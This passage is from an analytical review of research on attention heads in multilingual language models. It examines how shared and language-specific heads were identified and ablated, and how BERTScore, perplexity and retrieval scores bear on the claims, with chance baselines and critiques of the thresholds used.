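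*Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists Llama-3.2-3B as having 28 layers of 24 heads, or 672 heads in all. The table below converts the percentages to numbers of heads, and its last two rows show the overlap expected by chance.

| | Aya-23-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the model | 1,024 | 672 |
| Heads on each language's list | 41 | 128 |
| Heads on every list | about 10 | about 34 |
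| Expected by chance, ten languages | 0.00000000001 | 0.00004 |
| Expected by chance, seven languages | 0.0000002 | 0.006 |

The chance figures assume that each language picks its heads at random and independently of the others. A given head in Aya-23-8B then has a probability of 0.04 of being on one list and 0.04<sup>10</sup> of being on all ten. For a model with $N$ heads, lists that hold a fraction $p$ of them and $k$ languages, the expected number of shared heads is

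$$N p^{k}$$

The table includes seven languages because it is unclear from the paper whether the lists covered all ten scored languages or only the seven in its summarisation test. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues specify that "all languages" means the languages they evaluated, and add that the shared heads matter more in some of these languages than in others.

### Why beating chance proves little

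Both models have far more shared heads than independent choices would produce, so the languages do not use unrelated sets of heads. There was already little reason to expect unrelated sets, because every list comes from the same network and Ma and colleagues had found strongly correlated rankings in multilingual encoders.

Some heads may also score high on almost any input. A head's gradient is the dot product of its output with the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, so a head that always adds a large vector to the residual stream tends to have large gradients whatever the text. Wikipedia articles in different languages also share features such as dates, numerals, punctuation and lists. A head that handles these would be among the top heads for every language even if it had nothing to do with grammar or meaning.

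Lists can also share heads because they draw on the same layers, especially when the lists are long. If all 128 heads on each Llama list came from the lowest seven layers, which have 168 heads in total, choosing them at random within those layers would put about 11 heads on all ten lists, a third of the number that Liu and colleagues found. If the Aya-23-8B lists were drawn at random from its lowest eight layers, the expected overlap would be only 0.000003 heads, because those lists are much shorter.

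Liu and colleagues do not report how much overlap to expect by chance, though even a simple baseline would help readers judge an overlap. Gandikota and colleagues report one when they compare their heads with a published list of 100 heads that attend to the part of an image being described. Three heads from one group of 18 were on the list, but chance predicts 1.6, so the overlap is weak evidence of a connection.

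LAHIS itself allows more demanding comparisons. Scoring heads on two separate halves of the English collection would show how much two lists of heads overlap when the language is the same. Scoring them on computer code, or on articles with their words in random order, would show which heads rank high without ordinary sentences. If the ten shared heads in Aya-23-8B also ranked highest on those texts, "general" would describe them better than "language-general".

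The size of the intersection is also a poor measure of how similar any two languages' lists are. About a quarter of the heads on each list are on every other list (10 of 41 in Aya-23-8B and 34 of 128 in Llama-3.2-3B). If the remaining 31 heads on each Aya list were unique to one language, any two lists would have a Jaccard index of 0.14. But a head missing from just one of the ten lists also drops out of the intersection. If each head on the English list had an independent 86 per cent chance of being on each of the other nine, about a quarter would be on all ten, and the Jaccard index between English and each other language would be about 0.75. Liu and colleagues do not report the overlap between pairs of languages, so their results are consistent with either case.

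### The unequal thresholds

The paper gives no reason for using the top 4 per cent of heads in Aya-23-8B and the top 19 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B. The label "language-general" is therefore stricter in Aya-23-8B, where a head must rank in the top 41 of 1,024 for every language, than in Llama-3.2-3B, where it must rank in the top 128 of 672.

Because the thresholds differ, the head counts also don't show that Llama-3.2-3B has a larger shared core. Lengthening the lists can only add heads to the intersection, and at 100 per cent every head would be language-general. At 4 per cent, each Llama list would hold 27 heads, so the model could have at most 27 shared heads rather than 34, and perhaps very few. Liu and colleagues may have gone as high as 19 per cent because lower thresholds gave too few shared heads, but they don't say so. If they tried several thresholds and kept the ones with the clearest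 effects, the reported effects would be somewhat inflated.

*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) shows how much the cut-off can affect the overlap between lists of top-scoring heads. It compares head rankings from two datasets in the image-and-text model Qwen3-VL-8B. Both ranked the same head first, but the overlap fell to 33 per cent for lists of about three to eight heads, then rose and levelled off at 80 to 85 per cent for lists of about 40 or more. Plotting overlap against list length for each of Liu and colleagues' models would show whether the shared heads form a distinct group or whether their number grows with the length of the lists.

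The choice also affects comparisons of the damage between models. Liu and colleagues report that disabling the shared heads lowered summary quality by an average of 19.2 BERTScore points in Llama-3.2-3B and 12.3 in Aya-23-8B. This does not mean that Llama-3.2-3B depends more on its shared heads, because more of its heads were disabled: 34 of 672, compared with 10 of 1,024 in Aya-23-8B.

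## What happened when the shared heads were disabled

To test whether models need the language-general heads, Liu and colleagues disabled all of them at once in Aya-23-8B and in Llama-3.2-3B and had each model summarise news articles. The average quality of the summaries dropped sharply in both models, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads made little difference. The losses ranged from 1.7 points for Hindi to 32.7 for Vietnamese. Readers cannot tell from a single quality score what went wrong with the summaries.

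### The summarisation test

The articles came from the dataset released with *XL-Sum* (2021), which pairs BBC news stories in 44 languages with short summaries. Liu and colleagues used 500 articles per language. Their prompt, written in the article's language, asked for a brief summary but didn't specify a language for it, so the model had to infer the language from the prompt and the article.

They measured quality with BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, define through two averages. Recall matches each token of the reference summary to the most similar token in the generated one, and precision does the same in the other direction. With $x_i$ for the vectors of the $k$ reference tokens and $y_j$ for those of the $l$ generated tokens, all scaled to length 1,

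$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} \max_j\, x_i \cdot y_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j} \max_i\, x_i \cdot y_j, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall is low when the generated summary leaves out content, and precision is low when it contains material unlike anything in the reference. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the losses are calculated from those scores.

| Model and language | Intact | Random heads disabled | Shared heads disabled | Loss from intact | Loss beyond random |
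|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aya-23-8B** | | | | | |
| Chinese | 89.1 | 88.5 | 72.0 | 17.1 | 16.5 |
| Hindi | 85.7 | 86.5 | 84.0 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Vietnamese | 79.3 | 77.8 | 69.0 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Spanish | 69.6 | 66.8 | 58.4 | 11.2 | 8.4 |
| Portuguese | 72.7 | 72.9 | 63.5 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| Indonesian | 68.3 | 67.0 | 47.9 | 20.4 | 19.1 |
| Korean | 84.6 | 84.8 | 69.0 | 15.6 | 15.8 |
| Average | 78.5 | 77.7 | 66.2 | 12.3 | 11.5 |
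| **Llama-3.2-3B** | | | | | |
| English | 56.2 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Portuguese | 59.1 | 61.2 | 53.9 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| Thai | 56.3 | 55.2 | 39.0 | 17.3 | 16.2 |
| Indonesian | 66.5 | 63.7 | 46.9 | 19.6 | 16.8 |
| Vietnamese | 71.4 | 75.5 | 38.7 | 32.7 | 36.8 |
| Japanese | 72.2 | 74.2 | 61.4 | 10.8 | 12.8 |
| Korean | 82.1 | 82.8 | 59.0 | 23.1 | 23.8 |
| Average | 66.3 | 66.8 | 49.6 | 16.7 | 17.2 |

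The table's figures give an average loss of 16.7 points for Llama-3.2-3B, but the paper's text says 19.2. For Aya-23-8B, the text and table agree on 12.3. The 19.2 may be a typing error for 17.2, the gap between the random-head and shared-head averages. Leaving one language out of the calculation would not explain it, because omitting Portuguese, which has the smallest loss, raises the Llama average only to 18.6. The 16.7 figure is safer, since it follows from both the printed averages and the seven separate losses.

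### Whether the heads matter in every language

All 14 scores fell, each to below the score with random heads disabled. This is good evidence that the LAHIS scores identify heads that the models need. The LAHIS scores were computed from Wikipedia text, but the effect also appears in a different task and a different kind of writing.

The result for Hindi in Aya-23-8B is doubtful because its loss of 1.7 points is smaller than the 2.8 points that Spanish lost when random heads were disabled in the same model. The Hindi loss is probably not mainly due to chance in the choice of articles, but disabling another set of ten heads might cause one as large. If the scores of individual Hindi summaries had a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the difference between two independent averages of 500 would be about 0.6 points, much less than the loss. In the other 13 cases, the loss exceeds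 every change, up or down, that disabling random heads caused in the same model, although for Portuguese in Llama-3.2-3B the margin is only 1.1 points.

The shared heads therefore rank as important for every language, but they can be vital for summaries in one language and almost dispensable in another. This finding also covers only languages that Liu and colleagues had already used to score the heads. Aya-23-8B also supports Arabic, Turkish and Russian, and XL-Sum has articles in all three, so an experimenter could disable the same ten heads and see whether the damage extends to languages that played no part in choosing them. English would also be worth testing, because the Aya test left it out.

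The cause of the uneven losses is unknown. Language alone cannot explain them, since Vietnamese scores fell by 10.3 points in one model and 32.7 in the other, while Indonesian scores fell by about 20 in both.

Rank may hide large differences in importance. A shared head in Aya-23-8B could rank first for Indonesian and forty-first for Hindi, and its scores for the two languages may be far apart. Adding up the ten heads' LAHIS scores for each language would show whether the languages with the highest totals also lost the most when those heads were disabled.

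Aya-23-8B may also have other heads that take over for the disabled shared heads better in Hindi than in other languages, like the backup components that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. If so, disabling the shared heads and the Hindi-specific heads together should do much more harm than the total from disabling each group alone.

The third possibility is that a BERTScore point is worth more in some languages than in others. Zhang and colleagues found that scores occupy only part of the possible range, because even unrelated sentences get a fairly high score. They measure this floor, $b$, for each language by scoring a million random pairs of sentences, and then stretch the scale:

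$$\hat{F} = \frac{F - b}{1 - b}$$

If the floor were 0.80 for Hindi and 0.40 for Indonesian, the Hindi scores of 0.857 and 0.840 would become 0.285 and 0.200, a loss of 8.5 points instead of 1.7. The Indonesian loss would grow from 20.4 points to 34. It would still be 4 times the Hindi loss, down from 12 times.

Liu and colleagues do not state whether they rescaled their scores or which model supplied the word vectors. The scale appears to differ between languages, because intact Llama-3.2-3B scored 82.1 in Korean and 56.2 in English, and it is very unlikely to be that much better at summarising Korean. Even so, a high starting score does not prevent a large fall. In Aya-23-8B, Korean began at almost the same level as Hindi and lost 15.6 points.

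### Poor summaries, broken text or another language

Liu and colleagues mention the repetitive or nonsensical outputs in one sentence, without giving counts or examples or naming the languages affected. They also did not measure the language of the output in this experiment.

The average can't replace the missing counts, because Llama-3.2-3B would lose 16.7 points whether every summary got 16.7 points worse or a third got 50 points worse and the rest didn't change. The heads would contribute a little to every summary in the first case, but the model would need them for only a third of its summaries in the second.

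BERTScore can also under-penalize repetition, because several generated tokens may match the same reference token. If a reference has four words, each with a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.4 to the others, an output that repeats one of them twenty times gets a precision of 1, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.71. Real scores would probably be lower, since a token's vector depends on the words around it and the twenty copies would have different vectors.

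*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested for such weaknesses by deliberately damaging good texts and checking whether their scores fell. Repetition fooled several metrics, but the paper does not list BERTScore among them. However, a metric passed if the score fell at all, even if the drop did not reflect how bad the text had become. BERTScore did fail on truncation, as its precision and F1 versions did not reliably score cut-off summaries lower than complete ones. A model that stopped too early after its heads were disabled might therefore look almost unharmed in the table above.

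Human ratings could separate these problems. In *Beyond N-Grams*, Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025) collected about 20,000 ratings of summaries in eight languages, mostly of XL-Sum articles. Raters scored coherence (grammar and readability) separately from completeness (how well a summary covers the main ideas). COMET, a metric trained specifically to judge text quality, consistently outperformed the other metrics that use neural networks. Only three of the eight languages (Chinese, Spanish and Japanese) are also in the ablation experiment, so the study doesn't show how closely BERTScore follows human judgement in Hindi, Indonesian or Vietnamese, where the smallest and largest losses occurred.

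Text in the wrong language is a bigger problem for the interpretation, because a change of language can look like a loss of ability. *Pay Attention to What Matters* (2024) compared BERTScores for summaries that should all have been in French. The French ones generally scored higher than those in other languages, which the paper takes as a sign that the metric suits the task. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) reports that after the model Qwen2 was trained to forget certain information, it answered most questions in Chinese, whatever language they were in. Metrics that compare an answer with an expected text then gave zero for every other language, which could easily be mistaken for successful forgetting.

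Liu and colleagues excluded Mistral-7B from the ablation for this reason. In a separate test with 100 articles per language, the intact model wrote in the right language for only 35 per cent of the Vietnamese articles, 67 per cent of the Spanish, 74 per cent of the Hindi and 78 per cent of the Thai. Its summaries of the Vietnamese articles scored 50.2 on average. After the researchers disabled some heads important for English, all of these summaries were in Vietnamese and their average score rose to 80.3.

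These numbers give a rough estimate of the average score for wrong-language summaries. If the summaries that were in Vietnamese from the start already averaged 80.3, the others must have averaged about 34, since 0.35 × 80.3 + 0.65 × 34 = 50.2. The same calculation gives 28 for Spanish, 26 for Hindi and 23 for Thai.

A switch to English could therefore account for the largest loss in the experiment. Suppose that, with its shared heads disabled, Llama-3.2-3B still averaged 71.4 on summaries it wrote in Vietnamese but scored 34 on those it wrote in English. Its average would fall to the measured 38.7 if 87 per cent of its summaries were in English, even if they were all accurate. Incoherent Vietnamese could produce the same average. A switch to English would mean that some of the disabled heads help to set the output language, whereas incoherent Vietnamese would mean that the heads are needed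 to write coherent text at all.

Llama-3.2-3B may have written some summaries in English even before the ablation. Its intact scores were 7.9 points below those of Aya-23-8B in Vietnamese and 13.6 points below in Portuguese. If many of its Portuguese summaries were already in English, fewer could switch to English when the heads were disabled, which would help explain the small loss of 5.2 points. English summaries could also explain why disabling random heads raised the Vietnamese score by 4.1 points, since the model may then have written in English less often. But Llama-3.2-3B is also the smaller model, and its intact scores may be lower only because it writes worse summaries in both languages.

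Existing methods could settle much of this. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026), which also studies summarisation, measures output language separately from quality. It checks the script of each token, then uses FastText to classify each line and the whole response. Classifying each line can catch an English sentence in a mostly Vietnamese summary that a single label for the whole response would miss. The token check would be less useful here because English and Vietnamese share most of their letters.

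Mondshine and colleagues measure repetition as the share of words in a summary that repeat an earlier word. In "the court the court the court", that is four words out of six, or 67 per cent. In the summaries they studied, the normal level ranged from 15 per cent in Chinese to 49 per cent in Japanese, so an experimenter would have to compare each model with disabled heads to the intact model in the same language.

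### Similar damage from single heads

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports comparable failures, found during a search for heads that specialise in mathematics or programming. A few "universal heads", usually in the first or second layer, affected many tasks at once. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B, zero ablation of a single head in the second layer lowered accuracy by 66.1 points in mathematics, 48.7 in programming and 32.6 on general tests. Performance on rhyming and swearing fell by only 3.8 points.

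Some of the outputs were repetitive or nonsensical. With one universal head disabled, Llama-3.1-8B often repeated a single sentence of its reasoning on mathematics problems. On one set of programming problems, it answered every question with a function that tests for prime numbers. Another universal head in this model attended almost entirely to the marker at the start of the text. Bair and colleagues suggest that this head may help give attention a default place to go, a pattern known as an attention sink.

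The heads that Liu and colleagues disabled may do similar upkeep, which would make them important for computer code as well as for every language. The uneven losses are consistent with this explanation, since the universal heads also affected some tasks far more than others. Random sets would usually miss such heads. Bair and colleagues list three in Llama-3.2-3B, and a random draw of 34 of its 672 heads has about a 14 per cent chance of including any of them.

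The high LAHIS scores are mostly in the lower layers, which fits this idea. But the paper does not list the shared heads, so readers cannot check whether they include any of the three universal heads. Repeating the summarisation test with those three heads left on would be more informative. If most of the damage disappeared, the average loss of 16.7 points would mainly come from disabling a few heads that the model needs for almost any text.

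No independent replication of the ablation appears to have been published by early December 2026. The closest test on the same model is in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, where disabling ten heads selected for translation reduced Aya-23-8B's translation quality in all eight target languages. The reduction was about twice that from disabling random heads in the same layers, whereas in the summarisation test the shared heads did about 15 times as much damage as the random ones. The two experiments used different heads, tasks and types of ablation, so neither confirms nor contradicts the other. Liu and colleagues link to their code but do not seem to have released the generated summaries, which other researchers could use to count repetitive and wrong-language outputs without rerunning the models.

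## Heads that matter mainly for one language

The label "language-general" is informative only if other heads matter for some languages and not for others. Liu and colleagues looked for such heads with the same LAHIS scores. For each language, they took the top 2 per cent of heads and left out the shared ones. This gives about 20 heads per language in Aya-23-8B and Mistral-7B and about 13 in Llama-3.2-3B. It is unclear from the paper whether lower-ranked heads replaced the shared ones, and if they did not, the numbers are lower.

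### Perplexity without a language's own heads

They disabled each set and measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles in the same language, then repeated the test with the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table shows a third of the results, and the percentage rises were calculated from the perplexities.

| Model and language | Intact | Random heads disabled | Own heads disabled | Rise, random | Rise, own |
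|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B, English | 8.18 | 8.26 | 9.57 | 1% | 17% |
| Aya-23-8B, Chinese | 8.66 | 8.94 | 14.1 | 3% | 63% |
| Aya-23-8B, Hindi | 2.89 | 2.92 | 4.08 | 1% | 41% |
| Aya-23-8B, Portuguese | 11.2 | 11.5 | 15.8 | 3% | 41% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, English | 8.36 | 8.65 | 10.01 | 3% | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Thai | 6.35 | 6.63 | 8.71 | 4% | 37% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Indonesian | 2.98 | 3.00 | 6.47 | 1% | 117% |
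| Mistral-7B, English | 5.08 | 5.17 | 5.73 | 2% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B, Thai | 4.35 | 4.36 | 7.70 | 0% | 77% |

Across all 27 tests, disabling a language's own heads raised perplexity by 13 to 117 per cent, while disabling random heads never raised it by more than 4.4 per cent. The scores therefore identify heads that the models use for these texts. But both the scores and the test rely on Wikipedia, so some heads may matter more for Chinese encyclopedia articles than for Chinese in general.

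English had the smallest rise in all three models. The training data contained far more English than anything else, and the models may process it with so many heads that disabling 20 does little harm. Alternatively, the heads that matter most for English may be among the shared ones, which stayed on in this test. Tokenization probably doesn't explain the result. English usually takes fewer tokens than other languages for the same content, so its rise would look even smaller if counted per article.

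### Effects on other languages

These figures alone don't show that each set of heads is specific to its language, because disabling the Chinese set might raise perplexity by 63 per cent in every language. Liu and colleagues therefore also measured how disabling each set affected the other languages. They found that for almost every language, perplexity rose most when its own heads were disabled.

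The effects are reported as increases in perplexity, which allow a fair comparison of different sets of heads within one language but make it harder to compare one set's effects across languages. Disabling each language's own heads in Aya-23-8B raised perplexity by 41 per cent for both Hindi and Portuguese, but the increase was 1.2 for Hindi and 4.6 for Portuguese, because Portuguese started much higher. A set that did the same proportional damage to both languages would therefore appear to matter mainly for Portuguese.

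A language-specific head can also matter for several languages. The selection removes only heads that are on every language's list, so a head on nine lists out of ten still counts as specific. The Spanish and Portuguese sets, for example, could share most of their heads. Comparing the overlap between sets with the damage that disabling each set does to the other language would show whether related languages share heads.

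In a different experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether the heads affect how a model uses information. They wrote prompts that gave a character, Alice, one occupation in one language and a different occupation in another, then asked in English what she did. The intact models tended to choose the second occupation, which was closer to the question. Strengthening the heads for the first language, or disabling those for the second, raised the share of answers that gave the first occupation by about 10 percentage points and lowered the share that gave the second by about 12.

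This suggests that the heads help models read text in a language as well as predict it. The size of the effect is less certain, since Liu and colleagues tried gate values of 0, 2, 3 and 5 and reported whichever worked best. They also don't describe a random-head control for this test.

They also trained the gates of each language's top 2 per cent of heads on 200 reading-comprehension questions. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.4 points across the three models, compared with 1.4 for random gates. But these sets included the shared heads, so the gain doesn't show what the language-specific heads contribute.

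### Restoring the right language by disabling English heads

One test used 100 articles in each of five languages. It included Vietnamese summaries that Mistral-7B wrote after some heads important for English were disabled.

| Article language | Share of heads disabled | Right language before | Right language after | BERTScore before | BERTScore after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 5% | 67% | 100% | 57.4 | 71.7 |
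| Vietnamese | 5% | 35% | 100% | 50.2 | 80.3 |
| Hindi | 1% | 74% | 100% | 70.2 | 85.6 |
| Japanese | 1% | 99% | 100% | 81.5 | 81.5 |
| Thai | 1% | 78% | 100% | 59.0 | 69.1 |

Liu and colleagues describe the amounts as 5 and 1 per cent "of English-heads". This must mean a share of all the model's heads, since 1 per cent of the 20 English heads would be less than one head. They therefore disabled about 51 heads for Spanish and Vietnamese and about ten for the other languages. They don't explain the difference, but Spanish and Vietnamese are the only two languages in the test that use the Latin alphabet, as English does. Most of the 51 heads would fall outside the top 2 per cent that defined a language-specific head in the perplexity test.

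Disabling heads can repair the output because words from different languages compete. Suppose that at the start of a summary an English word has a score of 5.0 and a Vietnamese word has 4.6. Softmax then makes the English word about 1.5 times as probable as the Vietnamese one. If the heads had been adding 1.0 to the English word's score, disabling them lowers it to 4.0, and the Vietnamese word becomes about 1.8 times as probable as the English one. The model could already write Vietnamese, and after it writes a few Vietnamese words, they make it more likely to continue in Vietnamese.

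*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* supports this account with evidence from another model, Llama3-8B. It examined the ten most likely next tokens after each layer and found that English tokens dominated the early and middle layers, even when the answer was to be in Arabic or Chinese. Tokens from the intended language overtook the English ones in the last few layers when the model answered in that language, but not when it wrongly switched to English.

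The researchers replaced only the first wrong-language token in each faulty answer with the token produced by a version of the model trained on multilingual instructions. Across 15 languages, the average share of answers with every line in the right language rose from 36.5 to 68.9 per cent. In Vietnamese, it rose from 11 to 62 per cent.

A tiny internal change can also switch the language a model answers in. In *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied a model that describes images. When they shifted its internal vectors in a middle layer towards the average vector for English, by 0.3 per cent of the vectors' length, every Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese answer switched to English. An opposite shift in the upper layers restored the right language in 70 to 100 per cent of answers, but the answers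 mentioned fewer of the objects in each image, with the average share falling from 52 to 8 per cent.

Text in the right language can therefore be nearly useless, so the BERTScores for Mistral-7B matter. They rose by 10 to 30 points in the four languages where many summaries had been in English, but barely changed in Japanese, where 99 of 100 summaries were already in the right language. The gains in the other four languages probably came from the change of language, and the ten or so heads disabled for Japanese were not needed to write good Japanese summaries.

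The experiment has no control in which random heads are disabled. Other disturbances might also make a model switch from English when it is almost equally likely to use either language, so disabling 51 random heads, or 51 heads important for Vietnamese, would be a useful comparison. Having the model summarise English articles would show whether it could no longer write English or just no longer defaulted to it. The second is more likely, since disabling Mistral-7B's English-specific heads raised English perplexity by only 13 per cent.

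The result also does not show whether each of these heads handles English grammar or makes English output more likely, since either could give the head a high LAHIS score for English.

### Sorting heads one at a time

*Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* sorted 384 later-layer heads of Aya-23-8B into its four classes by masking heads and scoring the model on the same 500 questions in English and Hindi. Masking a head could change the English score, the Hindi score, both or neither, and heads that changed neither counted as miscellaneous. The paper used a version of the model compressed to 4 bits per weight, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge.

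The study reports no error bars and sets no minimum size for a change to count as an effect. If accuracy is about 70 per cent, a single score from 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points. Comparing answers to the same questions before and after masking is more precise, because only answers that change affect the difference. If 13 answers change and each is equally likely to improve or get worse, the standard error of the difference is √13, or about 3.6 questions (0.7 points).

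Even with that precision, 384 heads and two languages make 768 comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 38 would look significant even if no head had any effect. Keeping the chance of any false positive below 5 per cent would mean counting a head only if disabling it changed at least 15 answers, all in the same direction. That is 3 percentage points of accuracy, a large effect for one head out of 1,024.

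The published lists look much like what chance would produce. They contain 31 English-specific heads and 12 miscellaneous ones, so the Hindi score stayed the same for 43 heads. The English score also stayed the same for 12 of those 43, or 28 per cent. If changes in the two languages were unrelated, 28 per cent of the other 341 heads would also leave the English score unchanged, making 95 heads Hindi-specific, about a quarter of all those tested.

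The study lists only the first ten Hindi-specific heads, which fall within the first 47 heads tested. About 12 would be expected there by chance. Class sizes like these could arise without any specialised heads if masking a head randomly changed two or three English answers and about 13 Hindi answers. This calculation assumes that any change in a score counted as an effect, and real effects could also be unrelated between languages. The lists are therefore weak evidence for specialised heads, but they don't rule them out.

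The study's examples also suggest that some answers are fragile. Masking any one of eight heads changed a correct answer about "insoluble uranium compounds" to "soluble uranium compounds", and masking any one of five others corrected a wrong answer about a treaty. The model probably scored the right and wrong answers almost equally, so many small disturbances could change which one it gave. It is less likely that eight heads each stored the same fact about uranium.

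A better test would sort the heads separately on each half of the questions and check how many stayed in the same class. To call a head English-specific, researchers would also need to show that its effect was larger in English than in Hindi. An effect that is significant in English but not in Hindi is not enough, because the two effects may be almost the same size.

Another limitation is that the study tested only later layers, to finish the project sooner, whereas Liu and colleagues found most of the high-scoring heads in the lower layers. Its judge also graded answers on their meaning, not their language, so a correct English answer to a Hindi question could count as right.

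### Where the specific heads are

Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *Soteria*, used a form of activation patching to find important heads. They gave models prompts containing several worked examples with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average from prompts with correct examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They used five tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving a word's opposite, translated into 12 languages.

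*Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* incorporates this work, so the two are not independent evidence. Both report that the strongest heads in Llama 3.1 8B are in the middle layers for most languages, but in the last four layers for those with little training data (Bengali, Tamil and Telugu).

The top heads for Tamil were concentrated in the last four layers. This probably has a systematic cause, since measurement noise would scatter them across the network. An unfamiliar script doesn't explain it, because the heads for Hindi, Thai and Arabic were in the middle layers. Late heads can raise the score of an answer's tokens almost directly, which may matter more when the earlier layers handle a language poorly. This explanation is a guess, since the evidence covers only three low-resource languages and one model.

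Language-specific heads also appear in the final layers for languages with plenty of data. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* studied heads that copy facts from a long text, in languages including English, German and Chinese. The language-specific ones were mostly in the final layers.

The three methods place important heads in different parts of the network partly because they measure different things. LAHIS measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, *Soteria* measures how well it infers a task from examples, and the third method measures how often a head attends to a fact while the model copies it. A head that is specific to Hindi by one measure may be unimportant or shared across languages by another.

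### How thresholds and languages move the boundary

Even with a single method, whether a head counts as specific or general depends on the cut-off and on which languages are studied. Suppose a head in Aya-23-8B ranks fifth for Chinese, forty-fifth for Greek and in the top 30 for the other eight languages. The lists of shared heads use the top 4 per cent, or 41 heads, so this head is not on the Greek list and counts as specific to Chinese. It would count as language-general if the cut-off were 5 per cent, or 51 heads, or if the study left out Greek.

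Llama-3.2-3B's lists hold 128 heads, so a head must rank below 128th in at least one language to count as language-specific. In Aya-23-8B, falling to 42nd is enough. Llama-3.2-3B's language-specific heads therefore show a sharper contrast between languages.

The number of languages in which a head must rank high matters just as much. Banerjee and colleagues call a head universal if it ranks near the top for at least 75 per cent of languages (nine out of 12), while Liu and colleagues require all of them. A head with an independent 90 per cent chance of making each language's list has a 97 per cent chance of being universal under the looser rule, but only a 28 per cent chance of making all 12 lists. With all 23 languages that Aya-23-8B supports, the chance of making every list would fall to 9 per cent.

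Adding languages to a study can shrink the set of heads shared by all of them, but not enlarge it. It can also shrink the set of heads exclusive to one language. For example, a head that matters only for German in one study may also matter for Dutch in a study that includes both. But each new language may have exclusive heads of its own.

*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* compared heads in Qwen2.5-7B across two sets of languages. The main set was English, Chinese, German, Swahili and Afrikaans, and the second replaced Afrikaans with Hindi, Dutch and Arabic. With the second set, the fraction of shared heads fell and the fraction of exclusive heads rose, although the model was the same. Publishing each head's score in every language would let readers apply their own cut-offs and see which heads change category.

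## Heads that retrieve information from the context in five languages

LAHIS ranks heads by how much a model's predictions depend on them, regardless of what the heads do. Researchers can also start from a single task, such as copying a fact from a long text, and look for the heads that perform it in each language. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) did this for English, Chinese, German, Swahili and Afrikaans in *Bridging Latent Reasoning and Target-Language Generation via Retrieval-Transition Heads*. Their study also has the title *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, so findings under the two titles come from the same experiments.

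In each of the three models, roughly half of the copying heads worked in all five languages. Disabling the strongest ones made two of the models much worse at reasoning. But in one of those two, disabling 50 random heads also lowered the mathematics score by almost a third.

### A sentence hidden in a long text

The needle-in-a-haystack test hides one sentence, the needle, in a long, unrelated text, the haystack. The model must then answer a question that only the needle answers. According to one needle, the best thing to do in Beijing is to walk in Chaoyang Park and have an espresso in the evening. A model could not have learned this odd advice in training, so a correct answer must come from the text.

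Patel and colleagues built haystacks from Wikipedia in each language and translated three needles with Google Translate. They tested each needle at 20 text lengths and 10 positions, which makes 600 tests per language. The needles do not match exactly across languages. In one English needle, a Mr Green can't "dive a car", a typo for "drive". The error is absent from the German and Chinese translations but remains in the Afrikaans and Swahili ones. This probably matters little, because a model can copy a sentence that makes no sense.

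The retrieval score comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. Whenever the model writes a token from the needle, they look at where each head's largest attention weight falls. If it falls on that same token in the needle, the head has copied the token. The score for one test is

$$\mathrm{RS}(h) = \frac{\text{number of needle tokens that head } h \text{ copies}}{\text{number of tokens in the needle}}$$

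Suppose the needle has 25 tokens, and the model has written "have a cup of" and is about to write "Espresso". If a head puts 0.30 of its attention on "Espresso" in the needle and less on every other token, its score rises by 1/25, or 0.04. If it puts 0.30 on "Espresso" but 0.35 on the first token of the text, its score doesn't rise.

Patel and colleagues average each head's score over the 600 tests and count it as a retrieval head if the average is above 0.01. This threshold is low, since a head can reach it by copying one token of a 25-token needle in every fourth test. Wu and colleagues used 0.1, which only 3 to 6 per cent of heads exceeded in the models they studied. With the 0.01 threshold, about a quarter of the heads in Qwen2.5-7B are retrieval heads in at least one language.

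The score also counts only exact copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score can miss heads that find relevant passages by their meaning, for instance when the model paraphrases the passages.

### How many heads copy in every language

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the model | 784 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
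| Retrieval heads in at least one of five languages | 203 | 183 | 212 |
| Shared by all five | 117 (58%) | 84 (46%) | 88 (42%) |
| Shared by all four without Afrikaans | 118 of 200 | 85 of 171 | 94 of 211 |
| Expected by chance, four languages | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The chance figures are calculated with the same formula as for the LAHIS lists, using the average number of retrieval heads per language. The real overlap is far larger than chance. Adding Afrikaans reduced the number of shared heads by only one in Qwen2.5-7B, one in Llama-3.1-8B and six in Phi-3.5.

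These heads have high importance scores in all five languages, and in each they attend to the word that the model is about to repeat. This shared attention pattern is good evidence that the heads do similar work across languages, but not that the model needs them.

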